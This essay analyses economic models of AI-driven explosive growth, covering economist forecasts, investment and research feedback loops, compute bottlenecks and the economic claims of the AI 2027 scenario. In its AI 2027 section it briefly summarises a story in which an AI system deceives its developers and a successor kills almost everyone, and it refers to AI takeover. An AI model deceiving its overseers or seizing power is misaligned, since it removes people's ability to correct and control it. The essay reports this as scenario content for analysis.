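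The low forecasts for the 2020s look reasonable even if AI becomes very capable. Those for the 2040s seem to depend more on thinking of AI as a better computer than on any bottleneck the respondents named. The economists weren't confident in their forecasts. Their median 80 percent confidence range for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent. The most optimistic fifth of all respondents mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

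### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when they break down the variance, or spread, of the forecasts. For GDP growth in 2045–2049, uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid accounts for less than 5 percent of the variance among economists and AI experts. About 69 percent comes from each person's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of progress, and 26 percent comes from disagreement between people about growth at the same pace.

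This result is weaker for 2050 because the descriptions stop in 2030. Two people can agree on what AI will do in 2030 but disagree about the following twenty years, and the method counts that as disagreement about economics even though it may be about AI. The result for growth up to 2030 is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because this problem is much smaller there and the pace of progress still accounts for only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

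The policies economists prefer are consistent with their expectation of gradual change. Seventy-two percent of economists support retraining for displaced workers, while 14 percent support a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. Several economists said retraining might not keep up if progress were rapid.

Threshold 2030, a conference held in Boston in October 2024, produced a similar split between imagined futures and forecasts. The organisers gave thirty economists, AI policy experts and forecasters three scenarios, the most advanced of which had AI outperforming people at all cognitive work by 2030. Writing about that scenario, participants described unemployment of up to 40 percent and governments paying everyone a basic income. But when they forecast 2030 based on their own expectations, they predicted 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians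 and a stable labour share. These responses are compatible, because someone can describe a disaster in detail and still think it unlikely. In a separate exercise, participants built models of how AI affects productivity, inequality and other outcomes, and used them to make numerical predictions for 2030 that did assume the advanced scenario.

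## Could investment and automated research make economic growth explode?

Growth could accelerate through two feedback loops. People could reinvest output in machines that do more of the work, which would produce more output to reinvest. AI could also do the research that improves technology, including AI itself. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it on its own.

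Economic growth explodes when it keeps speeding up. In Korinek and Suh's main model, once machines can do everything, output grows by a steady 18 percent a year because the level of technology, A, stays at 0.5. If A doubled, growth would rise to 43 percent. In their 2019 chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished explosions in which output stays finite at every date from singularities, in which output becomes infinite on a definite date. For example, if the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the economy passes every finite size within 40 years. No real economy could do that, so a singularity in a model means that growth would speed up until it met some limit the model leaves out.

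### Reinvesting output in machines

Epoch AI's *GATE* model follows the first loop, in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output is reinvested. The default settings in the model's documentation can be used to quantify each step.

Investment in AI pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, the number of operations the chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

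Expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive because it takes new factories and specialised equipment. Under the default settings, adding half as many chips in a year as already exist makes each chip cost almost four times as much as it would in a very slow expansion, and adding as many as already exist makes each cost ten times as much. Expanding ordinary capital quickly also raises its cost, but less steeply.

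Some of the effective compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. Training a system that can do every task takes 10^36.5 effective operations, about 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. Giving a system more computing time per problem can replace some of the training, which reduces that factor to about 200 million. Past a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training lets AI do roughly another 13 percent of all tasks. The requirement for full automation is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI's range for it is 10^33 to 10^41 effective operations, so the date of full automation is very uncertain even if everything else in the model is right.

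Running the systems costs money too. Replacing one person on the hardest tasks takes 10^24 effective operations a year. Without better algorithms, that would require about 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $1 million in total. The easiest tasks take a billionth as much computation.

The model then calculates output as

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

where T is the combined work of people and AI, K is ordinary capital and F is land and other resources that nobody can multiply. The exponents α and μ are the weights of capital and of those resources. F slows growth only if μ is above zero. A is constant, so AI doesn't improve technology outside its own field. Within T, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61.

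In the model, a planner makes the saving and investment decisions and knows how the economy will develop. The planner is willing to invest enormous sums early because full automation would replace work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default run with a cautious one that adds three obstacles. AI developers act as if research were less productive than it is, because they don't capture all of its benefits. Investors believe there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. And workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks.

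| | Default run | Cautious run |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | 24% of world output, or $25 trillion | About 15%, or roughly $16 trillion (without the limit on workers moving) |
| World growth during partial automation | Above 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks | 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Growth above 30% a year | When AI can do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks | Around full automation |

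In the default run of Epoch AI's model, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. The hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted to this figure with disbelief, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the group's forecasts.

Growth can take off while people still do most tasks, even though tasks are complements. Suppose AI makes the first 30 percent of tasks free and the people who did them move to the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the economy then has about 2.5 times as much effective labour, or 1.7 times as much if those people can't move. Spread over five years, the 2.5-fold gain amounts to growth of about 20 percent a year. High growth in the middle of automation can therefore be a one-time gain that occurs over a few years, and it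 becomes an explosion only if automation continues.

The investment figures are a bigger problem for the model. Companies spent roughly $200 billion on AI computing in 2024, less than a hundredth of what the planner would have spent the following year. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. But they accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong, such as the cost of robots or the likelihood of heavy taxes on AI profits. Errors in the model seem to explain more of the gap than underinvestment does. Even in the cautious run, investment is about $16 trillion, and the pessimistic investors in that run always turn out to be wrong, because full automation remains possible whatever they believe.

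Several of the simplifications that *GATE* lists speed up growth in its model. The model leaves out the robots AI would need for physical work, and it assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. It also treats all computation as interchangeable, but research cited in the paper suggests that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Under that limit, with the model's default settings, better algorithms would have to make each operation between a thousand and a million times more effective before AI could do every task.

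Other omissions make the model's growth estimates too low. In the model, AI doesn't speed up research in medicine, materials science or any other field outside AI. The developers left this out partly because, under many settings, including it would make future consumption infinite and the planner's problem very hard to solve. The model therefore can't show what happens when both loops operate at full strength.

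### When new ideas get harder to find

Research doesn't automatically produce faster growth, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up. Economists describe this with semi-endogenous growth models, in which lasting growth needs an ever-larger research effort. A common version is

growth rate of ideas = q R^λ / Q^(1−φ)

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps, and 1−φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from 2020. This makes 1−φ equal to 3. Each doubling of the stock of ideas then makes progress eight times harder, so research effort has to grow three times as fast as ideas just to keep progress steady.

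For most of history, research effort could grow only as fast as societies trained and paid more researchers. If machines do research, better technology can also increase research effort. Explosive growth then depends on whether this effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Korinek and Suh add a research sector to their model and show in Proposition 11 that enough automation leads to a singularity. This extension assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which makes the condition easy to work out. Let machines do the same share of tasks, Φ, in production and in research, and suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further, until both output and the stock of machines are 1/(1−Φ) percent larger. Machines do only the share Φ of research, so research effort rises by Φ/(1−Φ) percent. Growth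 explodes if this is more than the increase in difficulty:

Φ/(1−Φ) > 1−φ

With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, the right-hand side is 3, so Φ has to exceed 75 percent. At 60 percent automation, a 1 percent improvement in technology increases research effort by 1.5 percent but makes ideas 3 percent harder to find, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. At 90 percent automation, the same improvement increases research effort by 9 percent, so each round is larger than the last.

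This threshold is further away than the starting point of Korinek and Suh's simulations suggests. The simulations start with 60.8 percent of tasks automated, but that figure assumes an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of one, the automated share equals capital's share of income, about 40 percent in the United States. Workers' share would have to fall from 60 percent to less than 25 percent before growth exploded.

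The condition also explains why Trammell and Korinek expect more from automating production than from automating research. Suppose AI takes over all research while machines still do 40 percent of production. A 1 percent improvement in technology then increases research effort by 1/(1−0.4), or 1.67 percent, still well below the 3 percent needed for an explosion. Automated research would raise the level of technology considerably, but its effect on growth would fade. If machines do all production, automating even a little research is enough to make growth explode, because the number of machines no longer depends on scarce workers.

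Korinek and Suh usually assume that tasks are complements, in which case automating 75 percent of them would not be enough to make growth explode. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of machines doing three quarters of the tasks could raise output to only 16 times what the workforce would produce without machines. Beyond that, growth again depends on people. An explosion therefore requires the human share of tasks to keep shrinking towards zero. Proposition 11 instead assumes an elasticity of one, so it shows that partial automation could be enough for a singularity, but not that it would be enough in the economy the rest of their paper describes.

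Automated research improves the outlook for wages in their model. After the wage collapse, the wage equals A, so it rises whenever technology improves. A would have to grow 2.8-fold to bring pay back to its starting level. This would take about 50 years at 2 percent growth a year, but it could happen much sooner if research keeps speeding up.

Ideas also become harder to find more quickly in some fields than in others. Epoch AI uses an estimate in which a 1 percent increase in cumulative research spending makes chips 5.2 percent more efficient per dollar. The figure for the whole economy is a third of 1 percent. Research on AI and chips could therefore explode even if research in general would not. The Anthropic Institute's model excludes this possibility because new ideas never improve AI in it. That helps explain why faster research adds so little in that model.

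### Why two papers from 2026 disagree

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips allow more software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

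Two technologies are enough to show how 5 percent could make a difference. Let s be the percentage by which software eventually improves when research effort on it rises by 1 percent, and let c be the same figure for chips. AI does all software research and a share a of chip research, with an elasticity of one between tasks. Software and chips contribute equally to the effective compute on which AI researchers run. Growth then explodes if

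s + a c > 1

If chips contribute nothing, s must exceed 1. If c is 5.2, as Epoch AI estimates, and AI does 5 percent of chip research, then chips contribute 0.26 and s must exceed only 0.74. Davidson and colleagues include more sectors and the extra research that higher output pays for, so several weak loops together can produce an explosion even if none could alone.

Jones and Tonetti study past automation instead. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total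 factor productivity since then would not have happened. Automation was so valuable because it kept moving work from people to machines, which were improving much faster.

For the future, they assume that people spend part of output on research, and that new ideas make machines better and allow them to take over more tasks. Whether this loop explodes depends on

D = [λ/(1−φ)] × [θ_L + θ_K s_K/(1−s_K)]

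where θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5 for people, 4.13 for machines and 0.36 for capital's share. A 1 percent increase in ideas then eventually raises output, and with it research spending, by about 2.9 percent. Since ideas get 3 percent harder to find, D is 0.95, just short of an explosion.

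They also calculate that if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, θ_K would rise to 9.96 and D to 2.06. Growth would then explode, but it would still take about 40 years.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, past trends | Jones and Tonetti, computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated to | Trends in AI progress | US private business since 1950 | US computer industry since 1987 |
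| Pace or extent of automation | All software research and 5% of other sectors | Initially 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year | Initially about 4% of remaining human tasks a year |
| Result | Singularity within six years | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Growth near 10% in 2040; infinite income before 2060 |

In the computer-industry case, growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice its actual rate, so the dates are probably too early even if machines begin to improve as fast as it assumes. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people always have to do some of them, growth in both cases eventually settles at about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

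The slow results come mainly from the assumption that tasks are strong complements. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, compared with 0.61 in *GATE*. If AI did a third of the economy's work at no cost and nobody moved to other tasks, output would rise by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, but by 87 percent with 0.61. Jones and Tonetti calculate that free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent even with an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. But that figure covers software as a product, and Davidson and colleagues are interested in software that does research and helps produce better AI.

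Small changes in the elasticity also decide whether growth in the past-trends case eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that links D to the data:

D ≈ [0.5 + x/(1−σ)] / 3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, this gives 0.98. Raising σ to 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, gives 1.3, which means an explosion, and anything above about 0.32 would be enough. On the other hand, if Deep Research overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, D falls to about 0.57. Neither number is known well enough to say on which side of the line the economy lies.

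Growth over the next few decades depends much more on how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks than on whether D is above or below one. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case, D is more than 2, but growth still takes about 40 years to explode because human tasks disappear slowly. In the past-trends case, income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth, whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

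Davidson and colleagues assume that AI already does all software research, so humans don't hold back progress there. They conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The speed matters because automating 5 percent of research tasks in the other sectors may contribute almost nothing if the share stays at 5 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of one, every doubling of AI's effort in those tasks raises the sector's research by 3.5 percent, without limit. If the elasticity is 0.3, however, even infinite AI effort raises it by only about 2 percent in total.

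Jones and Tonetti reply that growth stays slow as long as people still do some essential tasks, even if machines do most of them very well. In a companion essay, Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But Jones and Tonetti say that once the last of these weak links is gone, growth would explode. They accept the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe but disagree about when it could come to dominate growth.

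The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two cases is not an upper limit for AI, although they call both cases extremes. Past automation, even in the computer industry, depended on people designing a machine for each new task. A system that learned all of software research within a few years would break that pattern. Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expecting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The post puts Jones's fastest result for that year at 13 percent, somewhat above the figure in the March 2026 version. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

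### Whether computing power limits AI research

Automating every research task would remove people as a bottleneck, but AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much limited compute would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

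The formula Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy can be applied to a single laboratory. Suppose the laboratory spends half its research budget on compute and half on researchers, and the amount of compute is fixed. If researchers then become free and unlimited in number, research effort rises by the following factor.

| Elasticity between researchers and compute | Largest possible increase in research effort |
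|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.61 | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is at the low end of the range, even perfect AI researchers would barely speed up progress until someone built more chips. At an elasticity of 0.9, the two are still complements, but the limit that compute places on progress is so high that it would hardly matter at first.

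Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and compute are substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, they are complements. The results differ because the models count experiments differently. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips can support many of them. If they have to test ideas on systems close to the largest, each experiment needs more compute as AI advances.

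Data from four companies aren't enough to show which model is right. The researchers in the data were also human, and their numbers grew far more slowly than the number of AI researchers could, so any estimate has to extrapolate well beyond what anyone has observed. Economy-wide evidence doesn't resolve the question either. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but it comes from industries where machines and workers do very different things. An AI laboratory might find it easier to replace a large experiment with careful reasoning about a small one than a car factory would to replace a press with more workers.

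Better algorithms can also relieve the shortage without new chips. An improvement that halves the computation needed to train a system of a given size lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at that size. This is part of the feedback that interests Davidson and colleagues. The improvement helps less if researchers use the freed computation to train larger systems and then have to run their experiments on those.

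Chips might sustain the acceleration if software can't. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors. It estimates the probability that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These probabilities are judgements, but their order makes sense because producing more chips adds computing power directly, without needing a continuous supply of new ideas.

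The chip loops are slower, however. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories in which the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. At that pace, companies could build only two or three successive generations of factories in six years, unless AI and robots made construction much faster. Software has no such delay, so a singularity within six years probably requires most of the early acceleration to come from software, where the evidence on compute is most divided.

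## Which economic claims in fast-takeover stories hold up?

The best-known takeover story, AI 2027, has so far been close to right about spending and revenue. Its account of AI research depends on an assumption about computing power that economists dispute, and its robot economy grows several times as fast as the fully automated economy in Korinek and Suh's work. But the AI systems in the story gain the advantage over people before most of the robots exist, so showing that the economy cannot grow that fast would not rule out a takeover.

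*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from late 2025. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that deceives its staff, and a successor kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and a small committee of officials and executives stays in control. The economic claims are similar in both endings.

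| Date in the story | Claim | Comparison with events and models |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion a year | Close to what happened |
| September 2027 | AI research moves about 50 times faster | Possible only if researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is up by 1 point | The rise in unemployment looks too small |
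| 2028 | GDP growth is "stratospheric" | Possible as a one-time gain if firms adopt AI almost at once |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | Conflicts with the present supply of parts and factories |
| From 2028 | The robot economy doubles in a year or less | Conflicts with ordinary capital, but perhaps not with robots that build robots |

The dates in *AI 2027* were somewhat early even for its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for the explosion in AI capabilities had moved to 2028 before publication, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

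### Spending, revenue and the pace so far

The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, though not all of it in data centres, and forecasters expected them to invest about twice as much in 2026. The story's $400 billion is less than 2% of the $25 trillion that the planner in Epoch AI's model would have spent in the same year. The story's early chapters therefore don't depend on unusual economic assumptions.

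*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but the project later wrote in a reply at Second Thoughts that valuations were roughly back on trend.

An AI company's revenue can't keep growing fivefold a year for more than a few years unless AI comes to do a large part of the world's work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and they expect it to grow five- to sevenfold a year from here. A company that started at $20 billion and grew fivefold every year would take in $12.5 trillion after four years, about an eighth of current world output.

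The authors have also compared the pace of real events with the story's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events were moving at 58 to 66 percent of the story's pace, and the August 2026 update estimates 70 to 90 percent. The two estimates are not fully comparable because the later one drops some old predictions. At 75 percent of the story's pace, AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027.

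### A fiftyfold speed-up in research

The story's most important forecast, of how much AI speeds up AI research, has done worse. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. They improve three times faster in January 2027, four times faster in March and about 50 times faster in September. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revised forecast published in December, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. One of the main reasons is that it predicts AI will speed up research less before that point.

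By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubles coding speed at the leading companies. The evidence behind this estimate is thin and contradictory. A study by the evaluator METR found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 percent. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff reported an average fourfold speed-up, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

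Kokotajlo assumes that the gain over unaided coding doubles every five months, and that AI could replace all human coders once it makes coding 20 times as fast. A speed-up of 20 times means a gain of 19. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, is more cautious and gives a 60 percent probability of automated coding by January 2030. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

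Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. AI 2027 includes this limit. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do the work of 15 million people, but research progress is only 50 times faster.

Whether even 50 is possible depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power. Suppose, as before, that a laboratory spends half its research budget on each and that its stock of chips is fixed. With unlimited free researchers, the largest possible speed-up is

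2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. A fiftyfold speed-up needs an elasticity of at least 0.85. Even the fourfold speed-up of March 2027 needs about 0.67.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a way around this limit. In a note, they explain that speed-ups above roughly 25 times require AI systems that choose and interpret experiments better than the best human researchers. Such systems would learn more from each hour of computing time, which the formula doesn't allow for. No economic model indicates how much better the choice of experiments could become, so this part of the forecast rests on the authors' judgement about AI research.

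The story doesn't need research to accelerate forever, however. It predicts that diminishing returns will set in quickly. In its example, AI that speeds up research a hundredfold would halve the cost of training a given system five to ten times within weeks or months, making training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper, before progress levels off. The economists' dispute over whether growth eventually becomes infinite is less relevant here than it seems, because even a temporary burst might produce an AI system far more capable than its developers.

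### Jobs and output before the robots

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. If people can do about a third of all jobs remotely, AI has taken over roughly 8 percent of jobs. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI by 2030 and unemployment rises by about 8 points. At the same ratio, unemployment in AI 2027 would rise by nearly 5 points.

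Although the story is about the end of humanity, it predicts a smaller rise in unemployment than an AI company's economic model does. The smaller rise is possible if employers cut jobs mostly by not replacing people who leave, or if AI creates many new jobs, as the story briefly suggests.

In one fast-takeover story, OpenBrain releases a system in 2028 that surpasses people in every field, and GDP growth becomes "stratospheric" before robots can have contributed much. Under existing economic models, a very large one-time gain is possible without much contribution from robots. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of US workers. Assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output would rise about 2.7-fold if AI made all their work free and nobody changed occupation, and about sevenfold if all these workers could move to the remaining work. These figures are upper limits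 because they ignore any shortage of machines and buildings.

A fast-takeover story has to assume almost immediate adoption. In the economists' extreme scenario, at the start of 2030 people use AI for only 60 percent of the work it can affect, and GDP grows by about 15 percent a year. AI 2027 reaches much faster growth about two years earlier, though even in that story new medicines move slowly through the drug regulator.

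Korinek and colleagues use AI 2027 as a benchmark for that scenario because published economic forecasts are far less dramatic, but this choice doesn't mean their model supports the story. In the scenario, people still do most cognitive work without AI at the start of 2030, whereas in AI 2027 people realise in 2029 that they are obsolete. The model also leaves out robots and catastrophic risks, the subjects of the story's last chapters.

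### How much investment a yearly doubling would take

In the story, AI plans production in special economic zones where governments waive most regulations. These zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and they grow faster because they trade with the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens the economy's doubling time from 20 years to roughly seven and a half months.

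An economy that relies on machines can grow only as fast as it builds them. The growth rate of capital is

g = s/v − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, v is the capital-output ratio (the value of all capital divided by a year's output) and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. A ratio of 3.5 means that it takes $3.50 worth of machines, buildings and roads to produce $1 of output a year. If people invest half of their output and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, then

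g = 0.5/3.5 − 0.05 = 0.093

or about 9 percent a year. The table shows other cases, with growth compounding continuously, so that a rate of about 69 percent is enough to double output in a year.

| Share of output invested | Capital-output ratio | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 2% | 32 years |
| 50% | 3.5 | 9% | 7.5 years |
| 100% | 3.5 | 24% | 3 years |
| 50% | 1.4 | 31% | 2.3 years |
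| 50% | 0.67 | 70% | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.44 | 109% | 7.6 months |

At today's ratio of output to capital, output could not double in a year even if people consumed nothing, so more saving can't produce the story's growth rate. Capital would have to become about five times as productive for output to double yearly, and about eight times for the faster pace.

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth rate comes from the same arithmetic, with a capital-output ratio of 2, saving of 56 percent and depreciation of 10 percent. For output to double every year in their model, each unit of capital would have to produce about 1.5 units of output a year instead of 0.5. Their model does not rule this out, but it doesn't explain why capital would become three times as productive.

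### Robots that build robots

The reply is that the figure of 3.5 applies to an economy in which workers are scarce. Machines sit idle at night, a shortage of electricians delays construction, and much of the capital stock is housing, which robots don't need.

If labour became free and unlimited while the machines stayed the same, output would rise 2.5-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and labour and a capital share of income of 40 percent. The capital-output ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.4, which allows output to double every 2.3 years. If half of the capital stock were homes and other things that a robot economy could do without, the ratio would fall to roughly 0.7, and output could double in about a year. This calculation is rough and generous, since robots are themselves capital that has to be built. Still, it suggests that a yearly doubling is less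 far-fetched than the first calculation implies, provided that robots replace people throughout the supply chain.

The argument in AI 2027 itself is weaker. AI 2027 estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But a car plant mostly assembles parts. It depends on mines, steel mills, battery plants and power stations, and a robot economy would have to copy all of them.

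A better estimate includes these suppliers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. An excavator needs steel, the steel needs ore and electricity, and the power station needs steel and excavators. The article calculates how quickly this network could produce a second copy of itself if labour were free, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the calculation, this holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

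The estimate describes an economy that has already automated physical work. It doesn't show how long that automation would take, and AI 2027 depends on it happening very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually much smaller machines built with nanotechnology take over production.

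In the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold within a few years. They attribute a factor of two to more productive workers, three to better-run organisations and two to more manual workers. The last factor would require about 60 percent of US cognitive workers to move into manual jobs. The models support part of this picture. In AI 2027, displaced workers pour into the special economic zones for very high pay, and in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations are a third higher than they would be without AI.

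A tenfold rise is less plausible with a fixed stock of machines. In the calculation above, even unlimited labour raises output only 2.5-fold if capital and labour are complements. The rest would have to come from new machines or much better use of the old ones. AI might reorganise a half-empty workshop to produce several times as much, but a chip factory or steel mill that already runs day and night has less to gain.

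Robot production also starts from a low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. High-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

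AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, includes vehicles and specialised factory equipment. Even if only a tenth of the robots were humanoid, the factories would need more than twice as many precision gears as suppliers can make. AI 2027 calculates that converting 10 percent of US car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month. By the same reasoning, making a million a month would require converting every US car factory, unless robots are much easier to make than cars.

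Humanoid robots may well be easier to make than cars, since they contain far less material. If 12 million of them worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 50 million people, nearly a third of the US workforce. The economic consequences would be large even without further growth.

The speed of the conversion is a guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it happens about five times as fast as the conversion of factories during the Second World War, because AI systems coordinate suppliers and tell each worker by phone exactly what to install. This coordination would remove delays caused by poor planning, but it wouldn't make concrete set faster or shorten the time needed to make the first machine tools. AI could, however, look for designs that avoid these steps.

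Even a robot economy that doubled every seven and a half months would take more than four years to grow from 1 percent of the human economy's size to 100 percent. In the story, about two years pass between the first zones and a robot economy that covers large parts of the ocean. The claim that a robot economy would eventually double every year is therefore easier to defend than the story's dates.

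AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, moves the dates but keeps the fast growth. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with agreed limits on AI and robot production. That is a doubling every 16 months. If half of output is invested, such growth requires a capital-output ratio of about 0.86.

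### Economists' criticisms and the authors' replies

Economists have criticised the methods of AI 2027 as well as its conclusions. Restrepo classes it as world building rather than traditional economics. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, endorsed a detailed critique of the model behind its timelines and thought the AI 2027 authors should have submitted their work to a journal.

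Eli Lifland and his co-authors published their forecasting models and have since rebuilt the timelines model. In the August 2026 update, Lifland writes that the old model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. This partly vindicates the critics, but it also shows that the group had not simply accepted the model's results.

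The objection that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth applies to the later chapters. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that growth has accelerated by several orders of magnitude over human history. The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this argument. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of about a decade "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the world economy may double every few months. Past accelerations are a reason to take another one seriously, but they give almost no information about whether it will start in 2028.

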